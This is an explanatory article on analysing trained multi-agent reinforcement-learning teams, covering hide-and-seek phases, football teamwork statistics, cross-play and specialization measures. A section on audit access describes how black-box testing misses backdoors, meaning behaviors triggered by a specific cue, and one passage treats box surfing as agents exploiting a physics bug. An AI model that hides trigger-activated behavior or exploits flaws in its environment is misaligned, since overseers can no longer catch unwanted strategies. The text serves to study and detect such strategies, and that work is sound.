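# Characterizing roles and strategies in trained agent teams

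## What a trained team leaves for the analyst to find out

An agent team is a group of programs or program-controlled robots that work together on one task. The programs may be players in a simulated game or language models that send each other messages. Engineers often build such teams by reinforcement learning, in which they let the agents act, score the result, and adjust the agents to make high-scoring behavior more frequent. The score, called the reward, measures how well the team did but doesn't specify how to do well, so the engineers don't know in advance what the team will learn to do. Characterizing a trained team means working that out afterwards from recordings, measurements and tests.

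In an invented example, four simulated robots patrol a compound with a north gate and a south gate. The team earns a reward of 1 for each night no intruder gets in, and 0 otherwise. After training, the owners record 1,000 nights, in which two robots normally guard each gate. The owners worry about a strategy in which all four robots go to the same gate and leave the other unguarded. The reward does not rule this out, because the team still earns 1 if no intruder tries the unguarded gate that night.

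### How reward trains a team

One complete run of the task, from start to end, is an *episode*; for the patrol robots it is one night. The *policy* is the learned rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it observes. Each robot has only its own sensors, so a robot at the north gate may have no idea what is going on at the south gate. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the policy of agent $i$ as $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, the probability that it takes action $a_i$ after the history $h_i$ of its own observations and actions. The joint policy of the team is then a product:

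$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Any coordination the team shows must come from separate rules that training has fitted to each other, because no factor in this product represents a plan the agents share.

The fitting goes in a loop. The agents play a batch of episodes with their current policies. The algorithm adds up the reward that followed each action, compares the sum with what it had predicted at that point, and changes the numbers inside the policies slightly, so that actions with better-than-predicted results become more probable. Then the next batch starts. The quantity that this loop pushes up is the expected return

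$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward for the joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams this way to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers among boxes and ramps that the agents could move and lock in place. Hiders earned 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them; seekers earned the opposite. The only other reward term was a penalty for leaving the play area, so touching a box earned nothing. The teams trained by self-play, so each faced opponents that improved as it did. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with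 ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. Although Baker and colleagues had written the reward and built the simulator, they expected the progression to stop there and did not predict the two further strategies that the agents learned.

All agents in the reported runs shared one neural network, and each fed it its own observations. Baker and colleagues also tried a separate network per agent, which reached the same stages but needed more training episodes. Designers who want a shared network to tell the agents apart commonly add each agent's index number to its input, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains. A shared network can give different actions for different inputs, although people often assume it can only handle agents that behave identically, according to *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). For example, a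 robot that starts near the north gate may go north while its twin goes south. So an analyst cannot tell from the architecture whether the agents do the same job.

During training, a second network, the critic, received the full state of the game and estimated future return. After training, the critic is not used, and each agent acts only on its own observations and memory. Amato describes this arrangement, centralized training with decentralized execution, as the most common one.

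Training produces a file of numbers, 1.6 million of them for the default hide-and-seek model, and a strategy like "lock the ramps first" isn't written anywhere in it. Listing every possible policy and searching for the right one is also infeasible. Suppose each of the four patrol robots could only go north or south, could only observe "intruder" or "no intruder", and acted three times a night. Each robot would have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible observation histories, which gives $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies per robot and $128^4$, about 268 million, for the team. Real robots have many more observations and act for hundreds of steps.

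A training run can leave records as well as policies. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions in an episode, for one agent or for the whole team. The owners of the patrol robots have 1,000 trajectories. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the policies saved at one point in training. The *seed* is the random starting value of a training run, and runs that differ only in seed can produce different behavior.

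*Strategy*, *role* and *phase* describe the analyst's interpretation of the team's records. A strategy is a pattern in the team's joint behavior that helps it earn reward, such as holding both gates. A role is a stable pattern of behavior that distinguishes one team member from the others, within an episode or across episodes, as when robot 3 always takes the south gate. A phase is a stretch of training in which one strategy dominates, such as when the hiders locked the ramps away.

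Some researchers build roles into training. *ROMA* (2020), for instance, encourages agents to specialize in sub-tasks that the algorithm detects, but the algorithm does not name the roles. *ExRole* (2026), which derives roles from recorded trajectories of language-model teams, describes its role names as interpretations of groups of similar behavior. An analyst who misnames such a group has no file to check the name against.

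### Why the reward does not settle the behavior

A team's reward curve doesn't necessarily show which strategy the team learned. Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this with a small experiment in *Beyond Rewards*. Three agents start at the center of a plane with three hills at equal distance, and each agent earns reward for climbing any of the hills. An episode lasts 50 steps. The researchers trained the team 50 separate times, for 100,000 steps each, and then picked two runs, A and B, with similar final returns. Agent 1 behaved the same way in both runs, but agents 0 and 2 went to different hills in run A than in run B.

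With three agents and three hills, there are $3^3 = 27$ ways to assign agents to hills, and in this experiment all 27 should yield about the same return. An analyst can therefore tell from the return that the agents have learned to climb, but has to look at the trajectories to find out which assignment they settled on in a given run. Omidshafiei and colleagues did this with a model that groups similar trajectories.

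In one two-agent coordination game, each agent can enter region A or region B. Both earn 1 per step if at least one of them is in A, and nothing if both are in B. The reward table therefore makes three joint behaviors exactly optimal: (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A). Over 50 training runs, the agents learned all three.

Hide-and-seek is some evidence that a demanding task can also leave more than one good way to play, as these toys with built-in ties do. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned a new skill, locking the boxes against the seekers' latest trick. Baker and colleagues say this was probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all.

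More evidence comes from researchers who swap teammates between runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual measure. Let $U$ and $V$ be two-player teams from different seeds, with players $U_1, U_2$ and $V_1, V_2$. Their cross-play score is

$$XP(U, V) = \frac{J(U_1, V_2) + J(V_1, U_2)}{2},$$

the average return when player 1 of each team plays with player 2 of the other. The self-play score, in this cooperative sense of the word, is the return of a team with its own members. A large gap between the two means that each team relies on arbitrary conventions from its own training.

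Suppose that in one training run patrol robots 1 and 2 always go north and robots 3 and 4 go south, and that in another run they do the reverse. Both teams guard the compound perfectly. But if robots 1 and 2 from the first team are teamed with robots 3 and 4 from the second, all four stand at the north gate. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that real teams trained with the same algorithm from different seeds also learned incompatible conventions and scored lower when mixed.

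But cross-play misses some differences between teams. In the hill-climbing experiment, no agent's reward seems to depend on where the others go, so mixing agents from runs A and B should leave the score unchanged even though the two teams clearly behave differently.

Seeds do not always matter this much. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated drivers trained with five different seeds did about as well with drivers from other runs as with drivers from their own. The paper attributes this to starting every run from the same kind of imitation-trained policy and using a penalty to keep the drivers close to human-like driving. How much freedom the reward leaves depends on the task and on where training starts, so an analyst has to check each case.

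### What the analyst has to work with

Which methods are open to an analyst depends on what the owners of the team hand over.

| Access | Methods it allows | With the patrol robots |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | Count events, measure who does what, group trajectories, read messages | See how often two robots stand at each gate |
| Running the policies | Chosen starting positions, altered situations, swapped teammates | Remove one robot and watch whether another covers its gate |
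| Internal states | Read-outs that predict facts about the world from a network's activations | Test whether a robot's network carries the position of a teammate it cannot see |
| Retraining | Transfer tasks (new tasks that test a particular skill), further seeds, teams with a planted strategy | Train a team to abandon a gate and check whether the analysis notices |

Some analyses need only recordings of a team. The method of Omidshafiei and colleagues needs only states and actions, not the policies, internal states or reward. Some recordings are more detailed than others. *s$^3$* (2026), a study of language-model teams trained by reinforcement learning, analyzes one of its tasks from the logs of about 155,000 teams and their 1.07 million messages, but uses full traces, which include the agents' reasoning, from only three points in training. Someone reading the traces would miss a habit of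 reasoning that appeared and disappeared between those points.

Research on AI audits usually assumes more access than recordings provide. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to choose inputs, run the system and look at the outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations and the ability to train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers code, data and documentation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model. Recordings give the analyst less access still, because the analyst cannot choose the situations.

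Casper and colleagues argue that even choosing the inputs is not enough. An evaluator can try only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and such testing has proved unreliable at finding backdoors, behaviors that only a particular trigger sets off. For example, a patrol team might leave the south gate only when a truck parks in front of it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, likewise expect deeper access to reduce false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous capability that exists. Both papers mainly concern single large models, but the argument should hold for teams too, since every added member multiplies the situations a tester would have to try.

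The levels of access do not form a strict order. Charnock and colleagues classify querying saved checkpoints as black-box access. They classify some further training as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues require white-box access or something close to it. An analyst may also have the code and the simulator but not the original policies. The analyst can then train a new team, but given the hill-climbing experiment, that team may not behave like the original.

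### Three questions that need different evidence

"What does this team do?" can be read as at least three questions, and an analyst who has answered one may not have answered the others.

The owners may want to know what the team usually does, which takes a fair sample of ordinary episodes. Recordings are enough for this. If the 1,000 nights are independent of each other, the measured share in which the robots split two and two is accurate to within about three percentage points, at 95% confidence. The figure holds for nights like the recorded ones, so if the recordings all come from summer, it may not hold in snow.

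They may instead want to know how two teams differ, such as the present patrol team and its replacement. Both teams then have to face the same starting positions and the same intruders, or the comparison will include differences between nights as well as between teams. If the claim concerns two training methods, the analyst needs several seeds per method, because even a thousand episodes from one run don't show how much results vary between runs. Wolski and colleagues trained eight seeds for every variant of their algorithm. In one variant, three of the eight were noticeably weaker than the rest, and an analyst who had only two seeds, both from those three, would have blamed the method.

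The hardest question to answer is whether a given strategy is absent. One recorded night with four robots at the north gate shows that the team can leave a gate open. A thousand nights without one only limit how often the strategy is likely to occur under the recorded conditions, and cannot rule it out. Suppose the robots converge on one gate only when an alarm sounds there, and no alarm sounded in the 1,000 nights. The owners could record 100,000 more quiet nights without seeing the strategy. They would have to sound the alarm, and they would also need an estimate of their analysis's *detection rate*, the probability that it finds an unwanted strategy if the team has one.

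## Counting events and naming the phases of training

The easiest way to start analyzing a trained team is to count events. A *behavioral statistic* is a number computed from trajectories, such as boxes locked per episode or the share of nights on which a gate stood empty. If the analyst computes a few of these statistics at many checkpoints, some will probably jump during training. The analyst then watches recordings from before and after the jump, works out what the agents are doing differently, and names the new behavior. But someone first has to choose which recordings to make, and that choice can determine what the analyst finds.

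### Choosing what to record

Checkpoints have to be close enough together to catch short phases. In hide-and-seek, the seekers could use ramps for only about 10 million episodes, in a run of several hundred million, before the hiders learned to take the ramps away. Checkpoints 30 million episodes apart could miss this phase. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) measured its players at 16 points over 80 billion simulation steps. Evenly spaced points would be 5 billion steps apart, but the first of the two phases it describes lasted only 1.5 billion, so it presumably sampled the early part of training more densely.

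Results can vary widely between seeds of the same method. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), a study of agents in a competitive painting game, compares ten seeds at the same point in training, and their win rates against a random opponent range from 55.7% to 93.9%.

Opponents also need to be chosen deliberately. In self-play both sides change together, so each wins about half the games whether or not their skill improves. For an earlier version of the agents in *Territory Paint Wars*, the self-play win rate stayed near 50% while the win rate against outside opponents fell to 21.6%. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by playing every snapshot against the same 13 evaluation agents, which differed in skill and style and took no part in training. A fixed panel makes results from different snapshots comparable, but it may miss tactics that the team uses only against its current training opponents.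 Recording matches against those opponents too is safer if the owners have the resources.

Starting conditions can also change a count when the policies stay the same. A game of hide-and-seek may contain three to nine boxes, so a hider team that locks every box scores 3 in one game and 9 in another. The analyst can report the share of boxes locked, or use the same set of starting positions at every checkpoint.

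Then the analyst must define each behavior as an event that a program can count. For the patrol robots, guarding a gate might mean standing within ten meters of it. Suppose a team sends all four robots north on half of the 1,000 nights and all four south on the other half. It averages two robots per gate, the same as a team that always splits two and two, but it leaves a gate empty on all 1,000 nights, while the other team never does.

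A count also needs a baseline. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), which studies attackers and defenders who fight along lanes, defines four signature behaviors and counts them over 100 independent runs. In one of these behaviors, several defenders converge on a single lane to stop one dangerous attacker. The trained agents scored very differently from agents that acted at random. This comparison rules out chance, but almost any trained agent behaves differently from a random one, so an earlier checkpoint of the same team would have been a harder test.

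### The six phases of hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek episodes lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96 steps, the preparation phase, no agent earned reward and the seekers could not move, so the hiders had time to rearrange their surroundings. Each episode had three to nine boxes (at least three of them elongated), two ramps, and walls and rooms in random positions. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

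At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them, and then hid inside. After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort and climb over. After 10 million more, the hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area, lock them there, and build their fort far away.

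This was the expected last stage, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box, and ride it to the fort. Baker and colleagues call this box surfing. It works because an agent in this simulator can move itself without touching the ground, and if it is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything. OpenAI, where the work was done, wrote that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies.

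About 270 million episodes passed between the appearance of ramp defense and that of box surfing, roughly 70% of the training up to box surfing. An analyst who had stopped at 300 million episodes, after a long stretch without a new strategy, would have had good reason to conclude that the agents had finished learning new strategies.

Throughout training, Baker and colleagues tracked the largest distance that any box or ramp moved during the preparation phase and during the game. They also tracked how many boxes and ramps were locked at the end of each.

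| Phase | First appears (episodes) | What the agents do | Statistic to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Hiders flee, seekers pursue | None of the object counts |
| Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders lock boxes into a shelter | Boxes moved and locked in preparation rise |
| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers climb in with a ramp | Ramp movement after preparation rises |
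| Ramp defense | About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away | Ramps locked in preparation |
| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers ride a box to the fort | Box movement after preparation rises slightly |
| Surf defense | After box surfing | Hiders lock all boxes first | Boxes locked in preparation rise again |

The statistics work well for forts and ramps. Seekers can't use a ramp without moving it, so a count of ramp movement is nearly a count of ramp use. Box surfing was the strangest strategy the agents learned, but the only trace of it that Baker and colleagues report in these statistics is a slight increase in box movement during the main part of the game. That measure doesn't distinguish a box that a seeker rides from one that a seeker pushes across the floor, so someone with only the curves would have had little reason to look at the recordings from that period. A count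 of time steps in which a seeker moves while standing on a box would have jumped from nearly zero, but researchers would be unlikely to define that count before seeing an agent surf.

Once the hiders had learned to lock boxes to prevent surfing, teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues interpret this as division of labor. The total alone is weak evidence for that, since two hiders who ignored each other would also lock more boxes than one. They also cite recordings in which hiders often each bring their own box to the building site.

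### How firmly the phases are established

The published curves show three seeds and their mean. Even if all three runs went through all six phases, three runs are too few to estimate how often a new run would. If only 37% of runs reached the sixth phase, all three runs would still reach it about one time in 20.

Averaging seeds can also make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose the hiders discover forts at 20 million episodes in one run, 25 million in another and 30 million in a third. Fort building jumps suddenly in each run, but the mean climbs over 10 million episodes, as if the hiders had learned slowly. This is a good reason to plot the runs separately, as Baker and colleagues did.

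The dates are approximate. Baker and colleagues place ramp defense at about 110 million episodes when they describe the phases, but in their study of scale, the default model takes 132.3 million to reach it. The two figures may come from different runs or from different rules for when the phase begins. Analysts can avoid this ambiguity by fixing a rule in advance, for example that ramp defense begins at the first checkpoint where hiders lock both ramps in at least half of all games and keep doing so at the next three checkpoints.

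Whether the later phases appear depends on how varied the training games are. Baker and colleagues removed the randomness piece by piece. All six phases appeared as long as the walls and starting positions stayed random, even with one agent per side and seven boxes of fixed shape. With no walls, teams of one to three agents reached only four phases. With no walls and one agent per side, there were two, and in some of these runs the hiders learned to run away holding boxes in front of them as shields. Training on smaller batches of experience also changed the outcome, and agents trained with the two smallest batch sizes they tried never reached ramp defense. The six phases therefore describe a game under a particular training set-up, and an analyst can't assume that another team will go through the same ones.

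Other groups have reproduced the earlier stages. *SRL* (2023), a paper on large-scale training software, lists running and chasing, locked-box shelters, ramp use and ramp locking in its own run of the game. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) reports four stages in the quadrant, a smaller version where the hiders defend one corner room. Neither list includes box surfing, so the evidence for the first four stages is much broader than for the last two.

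The quadrant also shows why statistics don't always transfer between environments. In Baker and colleagues' version, agents can lock boxes but not ramps, so the hiders defend themselves by pulling the ramp into the room before they block the doors. The number of locked ramps stays at zero, and an analyst who reused that statistic from the main game would wrongly conclude that the hiders never learned ramp defense. *AutoDIME* (2022), which uses a slightly modified quadrant, tracks ramp movement instead. A rise in the average distance the ramp travels marks ramp use, because the seekers have to drag it to the hiders. In a single-seed plot, ramp movement during preparation also rises with the hiders' reward, which is consistent with hiders fetching the ramp first.

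### Measuring teamwork in football

Events in hide-and-seek are easy to count because a box is either locked or not, but in football the analyst has to derive measures of teamwork from positions and touches. Liu and colleagues trained simulated humanoid players with 56 controllable joints to play two against two. Both players on a team earned reward when their side scored, with some extra rewards to get learning started. At each snapshot, the researchers took the three highest-rated players from a population of 16, had each play 100 episodes of 90 seconds against the evaluation agents, and averaged the results.

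One of their statistics is division of labor, and the paper defines it in two ways. The main text gives the proportion of time steps in which exactly one player on the team is within two meters of the ball. The appendix gives

$$\mathrm{DOL} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{both players within 2 m})}{P(\text{at least one player within 2 m})}.$$

Suppose at least one player is near the ball half of the time, and both are near it 10% of the time. The first definition gives 0.4 and the second gives 0.8. The second doesn't fall merely because the other team has the ball. The fully trained players score above 0.85. Under the second definition, both players are near the ball in less than 15% of the moments when at least one is, whereas under the first, exactly one player would be near it for more than 85% of the match. Readers need to know which formula produced this figure before comparing another team with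 it.

A pass is any pair of consecutive touches by teammates without a goal in between. *Pass frequency* is the share of touches that are passes of at least five meters, and *pass range* is the share of passes that travel at least ten meters. These measures are easy to compute, but they don't distinguish intended passes from mis-hit balls that happen to roll to a teammate. Such accidents should not become steadily more common with training, however.

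The most elaborate statistic comes from the analysis of human matches. *Off-ball scoring opportunity*, or OBSO, estimates how likely it is that a player without the ball will soon score. For every position $x$ on the pitch it multiplies three probabilities:

$$\mathrm{OBSO}(x) = P_{\text{ball}}(x)\, P_{\text{control}}(x)\, P_{\text{score}}(x).$$

$P_{\text{ball}}$ is the probability that the ball goes to $x$ next. $P_{\text{control}}$ is the probability that the player gets there in time and controls it, which depends on the ball's flight time, the player's running speed and a reaction time. $P_{\text{score}}$ is the probability of scoring from $x$, which depends on the distance to the goal. If the three are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the opportunity at that position is 0.03. Liu and colleagues measure this value for the receiver at the moment of the pass and average it over passes of 15 meters or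 more, so the average doesn't count excellent positions where a player never gets the ball.

By these measures, training has two phases. In roughly the first 24 hours, running speed and possession rise quickly, and after six hours the players can get up from 80% of their falls. Division of labor gets worse during this phase because both players chase the ball. In the second phase, division of labor improves, OBSO rises, and passes become more frequent and longer. By the end of six weeks, 6% of touches are passes, and about 40% of passes travel more than ten meters, up from less than 20% after one day.

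In the second phase, the share of time in which both teammates are near the ball falls, but the share in which at least one of them is near it stays high, so one player goes for the ball while the other stays away. The first statistic alone could also mean that both players had learned to avoid the ball.

Liu and colleagues stress that the reward doesn't directly encourage high OBSO, and they take the rise in OBSO as a sign that coordination came from the pressure to win. The case is slightly weaker for division of labor. A player earns one of the extra rewards for running toward the ball only while closest to it on the team, so the other player gets nothing from this term for joining the chase. This reward can't fully explain the behavior, because division of labor first fell under the same kind of reward, but an analyst should read the reward terms before calling a behavior emergent.

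Liu and colleagues fit the parameters of the OBSO model, such as the players' running speed, separately at each snapshot. This makes the estimates more realistic for each team, but it also changes the measure from one snapshot to the next. Some of the rise in OBSO may come from players running faster, and so controlling more of the pitch, rather than choosing better positions. The error bars cover variation between episodes for the three best players of one population, but not variation between independent training runs.

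### How the size of the bins changes the answer

An analyst can also record where agents spend their time and look for patterns afterwards, without naming events first. The analyst then has to choose how finely to divide the space, instead of which events to count. Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022) studied this approach for the US Army in *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, using a game in which three pursuers try to collide with one evader on an open, bounded plane.

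They trained all four agents together once, then kept the evader's policy fixed and replaced the pursuers with agents that followed simple scripts. A *Chaser* heads for the evader's current position, and an *Interceptor* heads for the nearest point where it can cut the evader off. They tested five pursuer teams, the original trained one and four scripted ones ranging from three Chasers to three Interceptors, and recorded 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps with each.

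For every episode, they laid a grid over the plane and counted how many steps the evader spent in each cell. They tried grids of 5 × 5, 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 cells, which turn an episode into a list of 25, 400 or 10,000 numbers. They then plotted each episode as a point in three dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the lists differ most.

On the coarse grid, episodes against the trained pursuers formed a group well apart from the others. On the two finer grids, that group merged with the group for one scripted team. Sharma and colleagues call it counter-intuitive that coarser data separates the conditions better. Sparse counts are a likely reason. With 25 cells, the evader spends an average of 40 steps in each cell, but with 10,000 cells it spends a tenth of a step. Two episodes with almost the same path then fill different cells, and the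 method treats them as being as different as two episodes with quite different paths. An analyst who started with the fine grid might have reported that the evader behaves the same way against the trained pursuers and one of the scripted teams.

The scripted pursuers serve as a check because the researchers know which condition produced each episode. Given the position counts, ten standard classification algorithms identified the condition in 96% to 99% of cases. This shows that the evader's positions carry a lot of information about whom it is facing. It's less clear that this shows anything about the evader's strategies, since the known labels describe the pursuers. The evader could follow one rule, such as keeping away from whoever is nearest, and still leave five different patterns on the grid.

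A simpler measure brought out the more interesting result. For each episode, Sharma and colleagues computed the evader's mean distance from its own average position,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{(X_i-\bar X)^2+(Y_i-\bar Y)^2},$$

which is the radius of the circle if the evader runs in circles. Against the trained pursuers it was between 0.75 and 0.85, on a plane that reaches from −1 to 1. Against all four scripted teams it lay between 0.5 and 0.55, and within that range the values fell into two separate groups. The evader did much better there as well. The trained pursuers collided with it 99,700 times in 1,000 episodes, and the best scripted team only 1,377 times.

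Sharma and colleagues conclude that a policy may contain effective behaviors that appear only when the opponents change, so it matters which matches an analyst records. Matches against the training opponents would all have shown wide circles, however many the analyst recorded. The result rests on one trained evader, and they say they need more data to confirm it. The grid also discards time, whatever the bin size, so an evader that circles clockwise leaves the same counts as one that circles counterclockwise.

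### What nobody thought to count

Box surfing slightly changed a curve, but the expected statistic would completely miss the strategy that agents found in a variant of hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets over the middle of an empty arena and rewarded two seekers for collecting them. Three hiders, who had seven long boxes, lost whatever the seekers gained. The researchers expected the hiders to build one big fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in.

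If the researchers had chosen their statistic beforehand, they would probably have measured the amount of food inside the fort, which would have stayed near zero while the hiders' reward improved. When reward rises while every behavioral statistic stays flat, the agents have found a behavior that the statistics don't measure. This warning sign is useful but not reliable, because a new strategy can appear without any improvement in reward, as surf defense did.

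A statistic can change without the behavior it is meant to detect. In a comparison experiment, Baker and colleagues rewarded a single agent only for bringing about situations it had rarely seen before. When the reward depended only on the boxes' positions, the agent moved boxes a great deal, so high box movement doesn't imply fort building or any purpose beyond moving boxes. The researchers also note that this statistic records how far an object moved but not in which direction. They expect that designing enough good statistics will become difficult and resource-intensive as environments grow.

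Outcome measures that depend on a strategy working are more reliable. In another variant, the hiders could eat food, but only while all of them were out of sight. The amount they ate fell while the seekers were learning to chase, rose when the hiders learned to build forts, leveled off when the seekers discovered ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to defend against ramps. This curve shows four phases, but the analyst still has to watch recordings to learn what caused each change.

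People name the phases afterwards, when they know how training turned out. "Ramp defense" is a good name if the seekers next try something other than a ramp, but surfing starts from a locked ramp, so the defense was incomplete from the beginning. Whether surfing counts as a strategy is also a matter of judgment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, treats it as an exploit of a bug in the physics simulator. Baker and colleagues list it among their six strategies, but their discussion also groups it with unwanted behaviors that they would like future environments to prevent. That group includes hiders who ran away from the play area behind a shield of boxes. *AI Finds A Way* recounts that early versions of the playground had no boundary. The designers changed the environment, so running away didn't become a seventh phase. Algorithms that group trajectories can recover some phase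 labels without a person's help, but someone still has to interpret the groups.

Some behaviors also come and go, so a record of the final team is a poor guide to what it did earlier. Seekers climb ramps until no free ramps are left. Football players stop dividing up the work, then later learn to divide it better. When Baker and colleagues tested checkpoints from each phase on new tasks, one skill was strong in the first phase and then disappeared. These detours matter a little even if the owners plan to deploy the last checkpoint, because an analyst can't tell from a dip in a statistic whether the agents have lost a behavior or merely have no occasion for it. For ramps, the analyst can find out by having late seekers play against early hiders, who leave the ramps free. Liu and colleagues likewise added tests in which they moved players or the ball and measured the response.

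### Hide-and-seek with pretrained agents

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) put agents built on GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, into the same game. One hider played one seeker, and the hider prepared the scene before the seeker took its turn. Both agents saw only first-person images, which a neural network generated from the simulator's geometry, and acted by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each agent reviewed its attempts and added lessons to a "playbook", a folder of text files that it could read in later rounds.

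In the recorded run, the hider had built a shelter from panels by round 4, and the seeker had carried a ramp to a wall and climbed over by round 10. In one game the seeker's jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again. Chi and colleagues compare these rounds with the roughly 25 million and 100 million episodes that the 2019 agents needed.

Their abstract calls this a substantial gain in learning efficiency, but in the body of the paper they rightly warn that the figures aren't a direct efficiency ratio. The agents of 2019 started with random weights and had to discover that boxes block the view. GPT-6 Astra already had general knowledge of tools and walls from its training data, and it may well have read about the hide-and-seek experiment. It had to learn how to carry out a plan it could probably have described at the start.

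The replication covers two of the six original phases, shelters and ramp use, in the original order. The order is weak evidence that the two kinds of agent learn alike, since a seeker has little use for a ramp until something blocks its way. The paper doesn't report ramp defense, box surfing or surf defense. Because each side had only one agent, the run can't show how a team divides up the work. The two milestones mark only when a behavior had appeared, so they don't show whether the hider built shelters in most games after round 4 or only in a few.

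The evidence comes from one run, with no object statistics. Results from the other worlds in the same paper suggest how much luck can affect a single run. A simulated wheel loader, trained with the same playbook method and scored on one episode per round, got 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 points out of 100 in four successive rounds. Testing whether pretrained agents go through the phases reported in 2019 would require starting several runs with empty playbooks, recording box and ramp movement and locking in each, and continuing well past round 10 to see whether the hider ever takes the ramps away.

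## Measuring whether team members have taken on roles

The statistics for hide-and-seek and football mostly describe what a whole team does. An analyst has to compare the team's members with each other to say that they have taken on roles. The analyst can compare what the agents did in the recordings, or run their policies and compare what each agent would do in the same situation. The two comparisons can give opposite answers when the agents share one policy but start in different places.

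### Who spends time where

When the analyst has only recordings, a natural measure of specialization is mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the agent reduces the uncertainty about its activity. For $n$ agents it is

$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_x p(x\mid i)\,\log_2\frac{p(x\mid i)}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x\mid i)$ is the share of its time that agent $i$ spends on activity $x$, and $p(x)$ is the average of these shares over the team. The formula therefore compares each agent's use of time with the team's average.

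Suppose patrol robots 1 and 2 spend 0.9 of their time at the north gate, robots 3 and 4 spend 0.1 there, and all of them spend the rest at the south gate. The team average is 0.5 for each gate. Every robot contributes $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.5) = 0.53$, so the specialization is 0.53 bits. With two gates the highest possible value is 1 bit, which this team would reach if no robot ever left its gate. A value of 0 means all four robots split their time in the same proportions.

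Now suppose a random draw at dusk decides which two robots go north. Over 1,000 nights every robot spends about half its time at each gate, so pooling the nights gives 0 bits, even though the robots had clear roles every night. Computing the figure for each night and then averaging gives 0.53 bits again. Both figures are worth reporting because the gap between them shows whether roles stay with particular robots or switch between robots from night to night.

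The nightly figure can also be high by luck. Suppose each robot ignores the others, flips a coin at dusk, and stays at the chosen gate until morning. On one night in eight they leave a gate empty, but on the rest they cover both gates, and the average nightly figure is 0.78 bits, higher than for the team that really divides the work. To see what luck alone produces, the analyst can build artificial nights by combining robot 1's record from one night, robot 2's from another, and so on. Robots that stay put and always split two and two score 1 bit on their real nights and about 0.78 on the artificial ones, while robots that flip coins score 0.78 on both.

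The result also depends on which activities the analyst lists. If the analyst had recorded only whether each robot was walking or standing, the four robots might well have scored 0. The same problem arises when choosing which events to count, and it is a reason to look for a measure that doesn't need a list of activities.

### Comparing policies at the same observation

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, compare the policies themselves. They collect observations by letting the team play, feed each observation to two agents' policies, and measure how far apart the resulting action distributions are. The distance between agents $i$ and $j$ is

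$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|\,n}\sum_{\mathbf{o}\in\mathcal{B}}\sum_{k=1}^{n} W_2\big(\pi_i(o_k),\,\pi_j(o_k)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of recorded moments and $o_k$ is what agent $k$ observed at that moment. $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least cost of moving the probability in one distribution around until it matches the other. System Neural Diversity, or SND, is the mean of $d(i,j)$ over all pairs of agents:

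$$\mathrm{SND} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(i,j).$$

In a one-dimensional version of the patrol, an action of +1 means full speed north and −1 means full speed south. Each robot draws its action from a bell curve with the same spread. The mean is +1 for robots 1 and 2 and −1 for robots 3 and 4, whatever they observe. The Wasserstein distance between two bell curves of equal spread is the difference between their means, so the distance is 2 for the four pairs with opposite means and 0 for the two pairs with the same mean. The SND is the average over all six pairs, which is 8/6, or 1.33.

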